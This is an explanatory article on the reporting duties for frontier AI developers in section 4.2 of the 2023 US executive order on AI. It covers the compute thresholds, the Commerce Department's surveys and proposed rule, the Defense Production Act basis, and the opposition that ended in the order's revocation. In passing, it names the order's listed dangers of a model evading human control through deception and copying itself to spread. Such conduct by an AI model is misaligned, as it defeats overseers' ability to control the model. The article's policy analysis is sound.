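# Opposition to the AI reporting rules in the 2023 US executive order

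## What did the 2023 order require AI developers to report?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal agencies, and most of this one set those agencies to work on subjects such as civil rights, privacy, jobs and the government's own use of AI. Section 4.2, however, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from the companies building the most powerful AI models, and from anyone who held the very large groups of computers used to train them. Think tanks, trade groups, investors and Republican politicians who favour light regulation attacked these duties until President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive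 Order 14148.

Section 4.2 of the order takes up about two pages of the Federal Register (2023), the government's daily journal of orders and rules. More than half of the section concerns foreign customers of American cloud companies, and only a few paragraphs are addressed to AI developers.

### The reports on models

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary 90 days to start requiring information from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" what the order calls potential dual-use foundation models. They had to supply it "on an ongoing basis", so a single filing would not be enough.

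Developers had to describe any training under way or planned, and the physical and digital security that protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and who possessed the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and how they protected the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a thief who copies them has in effect stolen the product. Developers also had to report the results of red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives, including any fixes that improved the model's results on those tests.

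Biden wanted a common standard for the red-team reports, so he gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, 270 days to write guidance on such tests. Until the guidance existed, companies were to report the results of any testing they had done on four dangers: help to non-state actors in developing, acquiring or using biological weapons; the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the writing of code to exploit them; the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events; and the possibility that a model could copy itself and spread.

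The clause covers testing that a company "has conducted". A developer that had never tested its model for biological dangers had no results to report, and section 4.2 did not require it to run any tests. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, first list red-team tests and secure weights among the order's requirements, but conclude, after reading section 4.2 more closely, that it mandated neither. They add, plausibly, that the reporting duty would still push companies hard towards both, since a company with no tests or security to describe would look irresponsible to the regulator.

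The order did not require developers to get permission to train or release a model. Section 4.2 set up no licence or waiting period, and it gave the Commerce Department no power to halt a training run because of what a report contained. If a company's red team had found that its new model gave real help with making a biological weapon, the company would have had to tell the government, but Section 4.2 would not have stopped it from releasing the model the next day.

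### Which models counted

The term "dual-use foundation model" carries most of the weight in these clauses. Under the definition in the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), such a model has to meet all of the following conditions:

- its developer trained it on broad data;
- it generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns from raw material such as text without people labelling the right answers;
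- it contains at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers whose learned values are the weights);
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to perform at a high level, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of the last condition. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically, or evade human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer releases it with safeguards meant to prevent users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

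This definition is hard to use as a trigger for reports, because nobody knows for certain what a model can do until after it is trained, and Biden wanted companies to report training while they were still planning it. Section 4.2(b) therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set measurable "technical conditions" for reporting and update them regularly, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until those conditions were set, the order required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes and proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations.

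The order's interim definition covers a model that "was trained" above the threshold, but the reporting requirement also covers training that a company has only planned. Commerce later removed this small mismatch by writing its own rule in terms of training runs.

### Training compute, with a worked example

These thresholds are measured in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic by a computer, such as one multiplication or addition. Most AI training uses floating-point numbers, the computer's form of decimals, so a common abbreviation is FLOP, for floating-point operation. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler stress that it differs from a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Their example is Nvidia's A100, a chip that can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs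 about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, and it would take about 530,000 of them to reach 10^26 in the same time.

An outsider can estimate a model's training compute from its size and its data. The usual formula, which the research group Epoch AI sets out in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 comes from counting. To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. To learn from the token, the computer then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, so four more. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token. For those, the formula counts only the active ones.)

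Take a model with 1 trillion parameters, all of them active, and train it on about 16.7 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations

That figure is almost exactly the order's threshold. A developer can do this calculation before buying any computer time, which is why the threshold could trigger reports on planned training.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists an outside estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, a little over a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. Heim and Koessler found no model officially reported above 10^26 as of July 2024, though by one estimate a biological model had already passed the lower threshold for such models. They say the thresholds were designed to capture future models. They also estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and at that pace a successor to GPT-4 would cross 10^26 within about 13 months.

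### Computing clusters

Section 4.2(a) also required reports on hardware. Companies, individuals and other organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they did not train AI models. For example, the owner of a big enough data centre had to report it even if only tenants used the machines.

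The interim conditions covered a computing cluster if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Reaching that speed would take about 320,000 A100 chips.

A cluster just large enough to be reported could train a reportable model in about a month. Running at its full theoretical speed, it would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days. Real training never reaches full speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% of full speed as typical for large training runs, which means the job would take between 23 and 39 days, or 29 days at 40%. A cluster with a tenth of the speed would need most of a year, and its owner would have had to report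 the model but not the cluster.

### Foreign customers of US cloud services

The longest part of section 4.2 deals with a different worry, that foreign hackers or hostile states might train dangerous models on rented American computers. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations for US providers of "infrastructure as a service", which rent out computing power over the internet. A provider would have to report to the department whenever a foreign person used its service to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would name the customer and disclose the training run. Providers would also have to cut off any foreign reseller that did not pass on the same information, and ensure that resellers verified their foreign customers' identities, including their means of payment and internet addresses. For the time being, these clauses covered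 any model that needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster of the size described above.

The Commerce Department proposed the rule on 29 January 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Providers would have had 15 calendar days to report a transaction, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024). The period would start when the transaction occurred or when the provider knew of it, and knowing included being aware that it was highly probable. The proposed definition of a large AI model was broad, according to another law firm's summary, Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence*. It listed malicious activities ranging from finding software vulnerabilities to social engineering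 (tricking people into giving up access) and disinformation. The rule, which one database lists as the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), was still a proposal in March 2025 (KYC stands for "know your customer").

The order's clauses on the cloud rule have a separate legal basis. In a message to Congress, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, Biden tied them to a continuing national emergency over malicious cyber activity. The order itself invokes the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers economic powers in such emergencies. Objections to the legal basis of the developers' reports therefore don't apply to the cloud rule.

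### The Defense Production Act

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) to require the reports on models and clusters. Congress passed the act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War broke out, and modelled it on the statutes that had let the government direct industry during the Second World War. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, traces its history. The original act also let the president fix wages and prices, but Congress allowed four of its seven titles to lapse in 1953. The remaining titles let the president require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other customers (Title I), pay for new productive capacity with loans and purchases (Title III), and use various other powers (Title VII). Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena,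 or otherwise" when needed to administer the act. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, uses section 705 to send companies mandatory questionnaires about industries that matter to defence, known as industrial-base surveys. Presidents of both parties have used the act freely. In October 2026 Trump announced up to $150 million of Title III money for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026), and a month later Newsroom America reported a BIS survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing in defence production. Critics of the order disputed whether section 705 covered reports on AI safety tests.

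BIS sent its first AI survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's 90-day deadline. The survey was mandatory and went to companies that the bureau had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS needed a regulation to turn that single survey into an ongoing requirement. It published a draft in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024 and gave the public until 11 October to comment. In the draft, BIS explained that a defence statute was relevant to AI because makers of military equipment, satellites and security software were already building AI into their products. The government wanted to know who was producing the most capable models, whether the models were reliable enough for such uses, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them.

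The draft covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. Its definition of a company included universities and research centres. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them large technology firms.

The procedure had two stages, a short notice and then a questionnaire. Developers had to email BIS a notice by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, listing what they planned for the following six months. If a developer planned in the spring to begin a training run of more than 10^26 operations in August, for example, the run belonged in the April notice. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the developer had 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the developer had 14 days to send a fuller version.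 If BIS only wanted clarification, the developer had seven days but could ask for more time. A developer with nothing further to report had to confirm this every quarter, and could stop after seven confirmations in a row.

None of this would have delayed training. A developer that decided on a run in late April and started it in May could lawfully have waited until the July notice to report it, and the run might have been over by then.

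Under the draft, BIS would ask about the order's three subjects: training activities, the weights and their protection, and red-team results. It would also ask for "other information" bearing on the safety and reliability of these models or on risks to national security. The preamble lists this fourth item among section 4.2's requirements, but it is not in the text Biden signed. The draft would also let the bureau ask about further topics, so a company could reasonably be unsure how much it would have to report.

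BIS also changed some of the thresholds. It kept the threshold for models at 10^26 operations but set biological models aside for a separate survey. For clusters, it kept the speed threshold at 10^20 operations per second, raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and removed the wording about a single data centre. The higher networking threshold would have exempted clusters with slower connections, but removing that wording would have brought in clusters spread over several buildings or sites, provided that the links between them were fast enough.

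BIS also settled some details of the calculations that the order had left open. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined step, which the draft counts as two operations, in line with industry practice. A company that counted it as one would have halved its total. The draft measures a cluster's speed "without sparsity", that is, without the shortcut of skipping zeros in the calculation, which produces higher figures in chip advertising. It defines training as any process by which a model learns from data, which includes later fine-tuning as well as the main run, but it has no instruction on whether a company should add the two together when checking its total against 10^26. The choice made little difference in 2024, since fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute of the main run, according to Heim and Koessler, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew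 of.

BIS was to treat whatever companies submitted as confidential. Section 705 forbids the government to publish this information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence.

### The light-touch view of rules made in advance

Most opponents of these duties took a light-touch view of regulation. Light-touch advocates hold that developers should be free to build and release products by default, and that the law should step in when someone has been harmed or is about to be, mainly through existing law on fraud, consumer protection, product liability and crime. They distrust duties imposed in advance because officials then have to guess which dangers are real before there is much evidence. A wrong guess can keep useful products from being built, and that loss is hard to see. They also expect paperwork to burden small firms more than large ones, and they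 suspect that a duty to report will grow into a duty to ask permission. Some also objected to the order's use of the Defense Production Act (DPA). *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the DPA "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that rests on an ever wider notion of national defence, though its complaint is about subsidies to favoured industries. The usual reply to the light-touch view is that a remedy after the fact is worth little if the harm is a pandemic or a crippled power grid, since no court can undo it and the developer could never pay for it. Reporting duties fall between the two positions because they apply before any harm has occurred but leave the decision to train and to release with the company.

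## Who fought the reporting rules, and how were they revoked?

Critics attacked Biden's order within hours of its release on 30 October 2023, but most of them said little at first about the reporting duties. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote a long analysis that day titled *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*. He gave the reports one paragraph, complaining that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act to require them. He worried more about the Federal Trade Commission, the agency for consumer protection and competition, because Biden had encouraged it to police AI companies more actively. He also expected the order's many instructions to other agencies to gradually turn voluntary guidance into binding rules. He welcomed its plans to ease visas for skilled foreign workers, though.

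NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, was harsher. Its general counsel, Carl Szabo, warned in *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order* that any investment in AI was now at risk of being "shut down at the whims of government bureaucrats". Section 4.2 gave nobody that power, and Szabo's statement mentions neither the reports nor the DPA. The same day, Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group founded by the industrialists Charles and David Koch, published *President Biden's Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration's Hostility* (2023). In it, the group's technology analyst, James Czerniawski, accused the White House of copying Europe, though he too liked the visa provisions.

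Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the FTC, singled out the reports sooner. He discussed them on the public-affairs channel C-SPAN while working at the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre in Utah. A colleague there wrote in the centre's *A Closer Look at Federal Policy on AI* that the reports might be the most troubling part of the order. Chilson later moved to the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, and became the most thorough critic of section 4.2.

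Two other trade groups wanted changes but did not ask Biden to withdraw the order. FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order* has their first responses. Tom Quaadman of the US Chamber of Commerce thought the order showed promise, but said that its short, overlapping deadlines would leave too little time for outside comment. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) was glad that the review of powerful models focused on national security, the economy and public health, but objected that the duties on private companies were "not well calibrated to those risks". In SIIA's own statement, he was "pleased with much" of the order.

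It is hard to tell from this what the AI companies themselves wanted. Google belonged to both NetChoice and SIIA, and Axios (2023) reported that several NetChoice members also belonged to groups that had welcomed the order. A large company could object through one association and show goodwill through another.

### From press statements to a campaign

Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the group's sister organisation, took the first formal step on 14 November 2023, when it filed two requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask federal agencies for their records. It wanted to know why the administration had invoked what it called emergency powers, as it explained in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI* (2023).

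Less than three weeks later, at a campaign rally in Iowa on 2 December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order on his first day back in office and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech.

Late in 2023 Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a manifesto against "regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". He promised that every penny the firm donated would go to candidates who shared its views and against those who did not. *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (Chatterjee and Bordelon, 2024), a Politico report of 26 January 2024, quoted the manifesto and described an organised effort aimed specifically at section 4.2. Staff for Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, told the reporters that his office was considering changes to the DPA to weaken the order. John Thune, the second-ranking Republican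 in the Senate, said he was working with Cruz to stop presidents from using the act to create testing rules for AI. Szabo of NetChoice expected "a swift rebuke from the courts".

The administration's defence was brief. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said Biden had used the act because there was a real national security concern, and a Commerce Department spokesperson called the reports an "information-gathering exercise" covering a limited set of advanced models. Some Democrats were also uneasy, and one of their staff members on the Senate Commerce Committee told Chatterjee and Bordelon that the act should not be used "in a heavy-handed fashion".

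On the day the Politico article appeared, BIS sent its first AI survey to developers, and Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued the Commerce Department and NIST. The suit was narrower than its publicity suggested. According to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024), the foundation had waited since November for a response to its requests and was asking a court to make the agencies hand over the records. Winning would have produced documents about the administration's reasoning but left the reporting duties unchanged. No court ruled on the duties before Trump revoked them. The few companies that had to report were best placed to challenge the duties in court, but they had less reason than the think tanks to quarrel with the department.

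Twenty Republican state attorneys general joined the opposition on 2 February 2024 with a letter to Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary. Sean Reyes of Utah led the group, which included the attorneys general of Texas, Florida and Virginia. His office summarised their argument as being that the Defense Production Act lets the president order the production of military materials but not supervise a new technology. The summary also said Biden had created a "gatekeeping function" through mandatory testing and reporting, although the order required only the reporting.

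The attorneys general's letter also included a complaint unrelated to the DPA. Fox News quoted their warning that officials might exploit their control of the technology for political ends, for example by suppressing a model's answers as "disinformation". The State AG Report, a newsletter on the work of attorneys general, recorded their charge that the order injected political bias into the management of AI risks.

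### The hearing on "White House overreach"

Opponents made their fullest public case on 21 March 2024, when a subcommittee of the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability questioned four witnesses for an hour and a half. The transcript is the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Nancy Mace, the Republican chair, opened by calling Biden's use of the DPA "quite frankly, illegal" and citing the attorneys general. Republicans had invited Thierer, Chilson and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, and Democrats had invited Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a centrist think tank.

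Chilson made the most detailed case. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) counted 136 tasks that Biden had given to agencies and calculated that the order was 88 times as long as the median executive order. He accepted much of it, writing that the president could tell agencies to gather information and apply their existing powers, and had the strongest authority when managing the government's own use of AI. But he objected to Section 4.2 because it put new obligations on private companies without a vote in Congress. When Representative Tim Burchett asked what goods the order directed companies to produce, Chilson answered: "Documents containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information."

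Thierer told the members that Biden had turned a law meant to encourage production "on its head". He also warned that other countries would not slow down. Saudi Arabia had just announced an AI investment of about $40 billion, and Biden's order did not bind developers there or in China. Huddleston worried that even the vague parts of the order signaled to innovators that they should ask the government before building, as they often must under European law.

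Mace was more interested in security. Hackers had broken into Raimondo's email the year before, and Mace asked whether the Commerce Department could keep the developers' secrets from China. Thierer and Chilson said no, Turner Lee said yes, and Huddleston said only that the government needed to discuss its cybersecurity. Chilson predicted that some developers would keep their models below the threshold to avoid the paperwork, and agreed that others could move abroad.

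Turner Lee replied that the order was preparation, not overreach. It followed voluntary steps, including commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023, and she thought clear expectations would help companies invest. She was less confident about the DPA. She told Burchett that the civil-rights aims under discussion did not need the act. Representative William Timmons asked whether an executive who failed to report could go to jail. Neither she nor Thierer could answer, and she conceded that the enforcement arrangements needed clarifying.

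Chilson had told the subcommittee that Congress was considering 28 bills on AI and that Biden had no right to act before it did. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, made the better political reply when he pointed out that none of the 28 had become law. He said that session of Congress had passed 31 laws in all, and half of them named post offices. He also reminded Mace that the Republicans' witnesses at an earlier hearing had praised the order, even though they too wanted Congress to legislate.

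Several complaints at the hearing described a stricter rule than the one Biden had signed. Mace said that firms had to share their secrets "on a daily basis", but the order said "ongoing", and six months later BIS proposed quarterly notices. She also said that developers had to notify the government if they were even considering new AI systems, leaving out the threshold of 10^26 operations. Huddleston told the members that developers of high-risk products had to submit to government-run red-teaming, which section 4.2 did not require. Burchett asked whether anyone had ever used the DPA to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. Thierer and Chilson knew of no earlier case, although Chilson noted in his written testimony that section 705 is most commonly used for industrial-base assessments, which collect information from companies.

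The members and witnesses also knew little about what the department was doing. Asked whether it had acted on the DPA provisions, Chilson said he had heard of a request to some companies in mid-December, which puzzled him because he understood that no existing model met the threshold. BIS dates its first survey to 26 January 2024, so either officials had approached companies informally before that or Chilson's date was wrong by a few weeks. The hearing took place eight weeks after BIS sent the survey, but nobody there mentioned it. The critics had a fair complaint, because the department was using a compulsory power and a committee charged with oversight could not establish what it had asked for.

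### What the opponents wanted instead

The people who wanted the reporting duties removed mostly proposed that Congress should decide. Thierer told the subcommittee that Congress should adopt a flexible framework based on risk, let existing agencies handle AI in their own fields, override state and local AI laws, and leave developers free to act by default. He modeled this plan on the approach that Congress and the Clinton administration took to the internet in the 1990s. Chilson wanted lawmakers to target particular harms regardless of the tool that caused them, arguing that fraud is just as bad without AI.

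The opponents disagreed about whether to leave AI to the states. Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican critic of the order, suggested doing so as a set of experiments. Thierer answered that too many different rules would raise the cost of compliance, and gave New York City's law on AI in hiring as an example of what could happen if every city had its own plan.

Others wanted to change the DPA itself. Thomas Kimbrell of Americans for Prosperity told Chatterjee and Bordelon that Congress should significantly reform the act or let it lapse. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* asked for tighter definitions and warned that companies might hold back from building new technology if a president could bring any industry under the act. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre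 at George Mason University, was more accommodating. It argues that Biden exceeded the statute by demanding disclosures unconnected with production or supply, but tries to show how a president could lawfully use the act on AI.

Few of these proposals would have done what section 4.2 was meant to do. If Congress had followed Thierer's or Chilson's advice, officials would still have had no routine way to learn that a company was about to train an unusually powerful model, or to see its test results. Light-touch advocates would not consider this a defect, because they think the government has little business knowing such things before anyone is harmed. The dispute was therefore also about whether the government should have this information, not only about which branch should write the rule.

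The appeal to Congress was also awkward for some of the people making it. Chatterjee and Bordelon reported that Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee were said to be slowing down all the AI regulation that came through the committee. Chilson's principled answer to this kind of objection was that if Congress chooses to deliberate, the president may not treat its slowness as permission to act. This is a sound point about the separation of powers, but it offers little to someone who thinks the risk is urgent, as Connolly did.

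SIIA and the Chamber made more modest requests, asking the administration to match the reporting duties more closely to the dangers, allow more time for comment and keep the regulators within their existing powers. The administration could have met most of these requests by amending section 4.2.

### Congress and the 2024 election

In July 2024 the fight over section 4.2 became part of the presidential campaign. On 15 July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, proposed a one-sentence amendment to a spending bill. *Amendment to H.R. 9026, as Reported* (Obernolte, 2024) would have barred the use of any money in the bill to carry out section 4.2. It was the most precise attack on the duties in Congress, because it would have left the rest of the order alone and needed no change to the DPA. Congress never enacted it.

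On the same day, delegates at the Republican National Convention adopted the party's platform. In it, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, which they said held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In its place, they said they would support AI development rooted in free speech and "human flourishing". The platform does not mention the reports, the computing threshold or the DPA.

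Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz explained their support for Trump at about the same time. Both cited Biden's policies on AI and cryptocurrency as a key reason, according to Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026). Mike Masnick, who wrote the piece and has no sympathy for either man, quotes Andreessen's suggestion that Biden's approach would bring a tyranny worse than anything the communists and fascists of the 20th century imagined. Masnick makes the opposite error and understates Biden's policy, describing it as an agreement on voluntary testing. That description fits the arrangements OpenAI and Anthropic made with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, but the BIS survey was compulsory.

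At the end of July, Cruz told his colleagues on the Senate Commerce Committee that well-connected AI companies were exaggerating the dangers of their own products so that the government would protect them from competitors. The speech appears in the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He preferred narrow bills such as the Take It Down Act, which he had introduced with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar to punish anyone who publishes fake explicit images of real people. NetChoice's opposition to the order complicates his account of who wanted regulation, because some of the largest technology companies were paying members of the association.

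Cruz also offered amendments, which the committee rejected. One would have stopped the president from regulating AI "unless explicitly authorized by an Act of Congress", the law firm DLA Piper (2024) reported. He also tried to remove a provision that would have given the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis. After losing, Cruz said he expected Trump to rescind the order if Trump won in November.

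BIS published its proposed rule in September regardless. On 7 October, four days before the deadline for comments, Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked the bureau to withdraw it, arguing that the rule abused the DPA, burdened developers and put their confidential business information at risk. BIS had not made the rule final when Trump won the election a month later.

### The revocation

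In January 2025, well-informed people were still unsure how much of the order Trump would repeal. Mehra wrote that he might repeal all of it or only part, and that repeal might not be a priority. The Washington Examiner's *Biden AI legacy could present next test for Trump and Musk* treated the influence of Elon Musk, who had become a close ally of Trump, as another source of uncertainty.

Trump revoked the whole AI order on 20 January 2025, a few hours after taking office, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Its opening paragraphs condemn diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, but it lists the AI order without giving a specific reason for revoking it. Trump also gave two senior advisers 45 days to recommend more of Biden's actions for cancellation, as the law firm King & Spalding noted. Americans for Prosperity celebrated the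 end of what it called a "classic case of government overreach", in a post that The Washington Times (2025) quoted.

Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, replaced Biden's order on 23 January and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump wanted AI systems free of ideological bias and called past policies "barriers to American AI innovation" (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025). The new order did not require developers to report to the government. It told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. It also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its instructions on how agencies use AI. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis suggested that the order's practical effect on the government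 would depend on those revisions.

Trump's revocation immediately removed the instruction that required the Commerce Department to collect reports, which was also the reason for the proposed rule. BIS never made the rule final, so developers never began filing the quarterly notices. BIS could still have sent AI companies another survey under Section 705 of the DPA, which remained in force, but no order now directed it to. It has since used Section 705 to survey manufacturers that use 3D printing.

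The answers to the January 2024 survey stayed confidential under the same section. Outsiders therefore cannot check the reports to see whether officials learned anything useful or whether any company was harmed by reporting, which are the things both sides would most like to know.

### How far did the campaign cause the revocation?

The dates are evidence against giving the campaign most of the credit. Trump made his promise 33 days after Biden signed the order, when the opposition consisted mainly of press statements, commentary and two requests for records. The attorneys general's letter, the lawsuit, the House hearing and the venture capitalists' endorsement all came later, so none of them can explain why he made the promise. He also tied it to censorship, which had been a minor theme in the think tanks' and trade groups' comments on section 4.2.

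The scale of the revocation supports the same conclusion. Advocates of light-touch regulation had focused their legal attack on section 4.2. Thierer and Czerniawski liked the visa provisions, and Chilson did not dispute Biden's power to manage the government's own use of AI. Trump could have removed only section 4.2, as Obernolte had tried to do, and kept the parts these critics approved of, but he revoked the whole order.

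Objections to the order's treatment of bias and discrimination explain this better. Turner Lee had praised Biden at the hearing for writing "equity" into the order, and many Republicans wanted that part removed. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, Cruz complained that NIST's guidance on AI risks, which Biden had made central to the order, listed the amplification of "systemic biases" among the dangers. The attorneys general, the party platform and the order of 23 January all raise political bias in AI. The platform's phrase "human flourishing" also appears in the new order's statement of policy. The new order has no comparable link to the argument about industrial-base surveys.

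A wish to undo Biden's work clearly mattered too, given the other 77 items on the list, but the new administration was also choosing, at least roughly, by what the orders contained. On 20 January Trump left in force another AI order, which Biden had signed six days before leaving office to speed up the building of data centres on federal land. Bloomberg Government's *GOP Sees Opportunity for Trump in Biden's AI and Energy Order* (2025) reported that some Republicans had said the order fitted their own aims.

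The light-touch advocates had some influence on that choice. For more than a year they had described the 2023 order as a government takeover that would give China the lead, and the White House gave much the same reason on 23 January. It said Biden had imposed "government control over AI development and deployment", in a release quoted in the Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China*. Horowitz's promise of donations also gave Republican candidates a reason to keep raising the issue, although it is impossible to say how much difference the money made to a pledge Trump had already made.

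Trump would probably have revoked the order even without the campaign against the reporting rules. None of the campaign's own methods had worked by the end of 2024. Congress had not cut off funding or narrowed the Defense Production Act, and nobody had obtained a court ruling against the reports. The campaign's influence is easier to see in the replacement order. A president who objected only to the civil-rights provisions could have kept a duty to report dangerous test results and dropped the rest. Trump kept no such duty, and the groups that had argued against one for fifteen months had no reason to ask him for it.

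## Did the Defense Production Act allow the president to demand these reports?

An executive order can bind a private company only if the president is using a power that the Constitution or Congress has given him. For the reports on models and computing clusters, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), but section 4.2 of his order cites the act without naming a provision. In *The AI Executive Order* (2023), a note to clients dated eight days after Biden signed, the law firm Morrison Foerster asked whether the act covered the reports but gave no answer. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that Biden was mainly using section 705, partly because the order's phrase "information, reports, or records" follows that section's wording. BIS confirmed this two months later, when it quoted section 705 as the authority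 for its proposed rule.

### What section 705 covers

Section 705 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the president require reports from any person, inspect their records and premises, and take sworn testimony. He can collect whatever is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the DPA. Congress specified that this includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The president has delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS. A company that refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which is a small sum for a company that can pay for 10^26 operations of computing.

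The scope of the power depends on the meaning of "national defense", which Congress has defined broadly. The term covers military and energy production, military or infrastructure aid to foreign countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". It also covers emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Mehra writes in her brief for the Mercatus Center that the original 1950 definition covered only military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

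The act defines critical infrastructure as physical or "cyber-based" systems and assets so vital that their loss would severely damage national security, including economic security and public health or safety. Biden's order lists almost the same harms in its definition of a dual-use foundation model, so whoever drafted it probably consulted the act. But the act's definition covers systems such as power grids, whose loss would cause these harms, while the order's definition covers models that could cause the harms themselves. The government therefore had to show that the reports would help it protect critical infrastructure, or serve national defence in some other way that the act covers, but not that AI models were themselves critical infrastructure.

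### The case against the reports

Mehra, a law student at Yale, made the fullest legal case against the reports in January 2025, the month in which Trump revoked the order. Her central argument has four steps:

1. Section 705 gives the president information only for administering the DPA, so the information has to serve the act's purposes.
2. The act's purpose is to make sure that the country has the goods and services it needs for national defence.
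3. Biden wanted the reports for other purposes, namely to guard against general social harms from AI and to prepare for later regulation.
4. Section 705 therefore did not authorise the reports.

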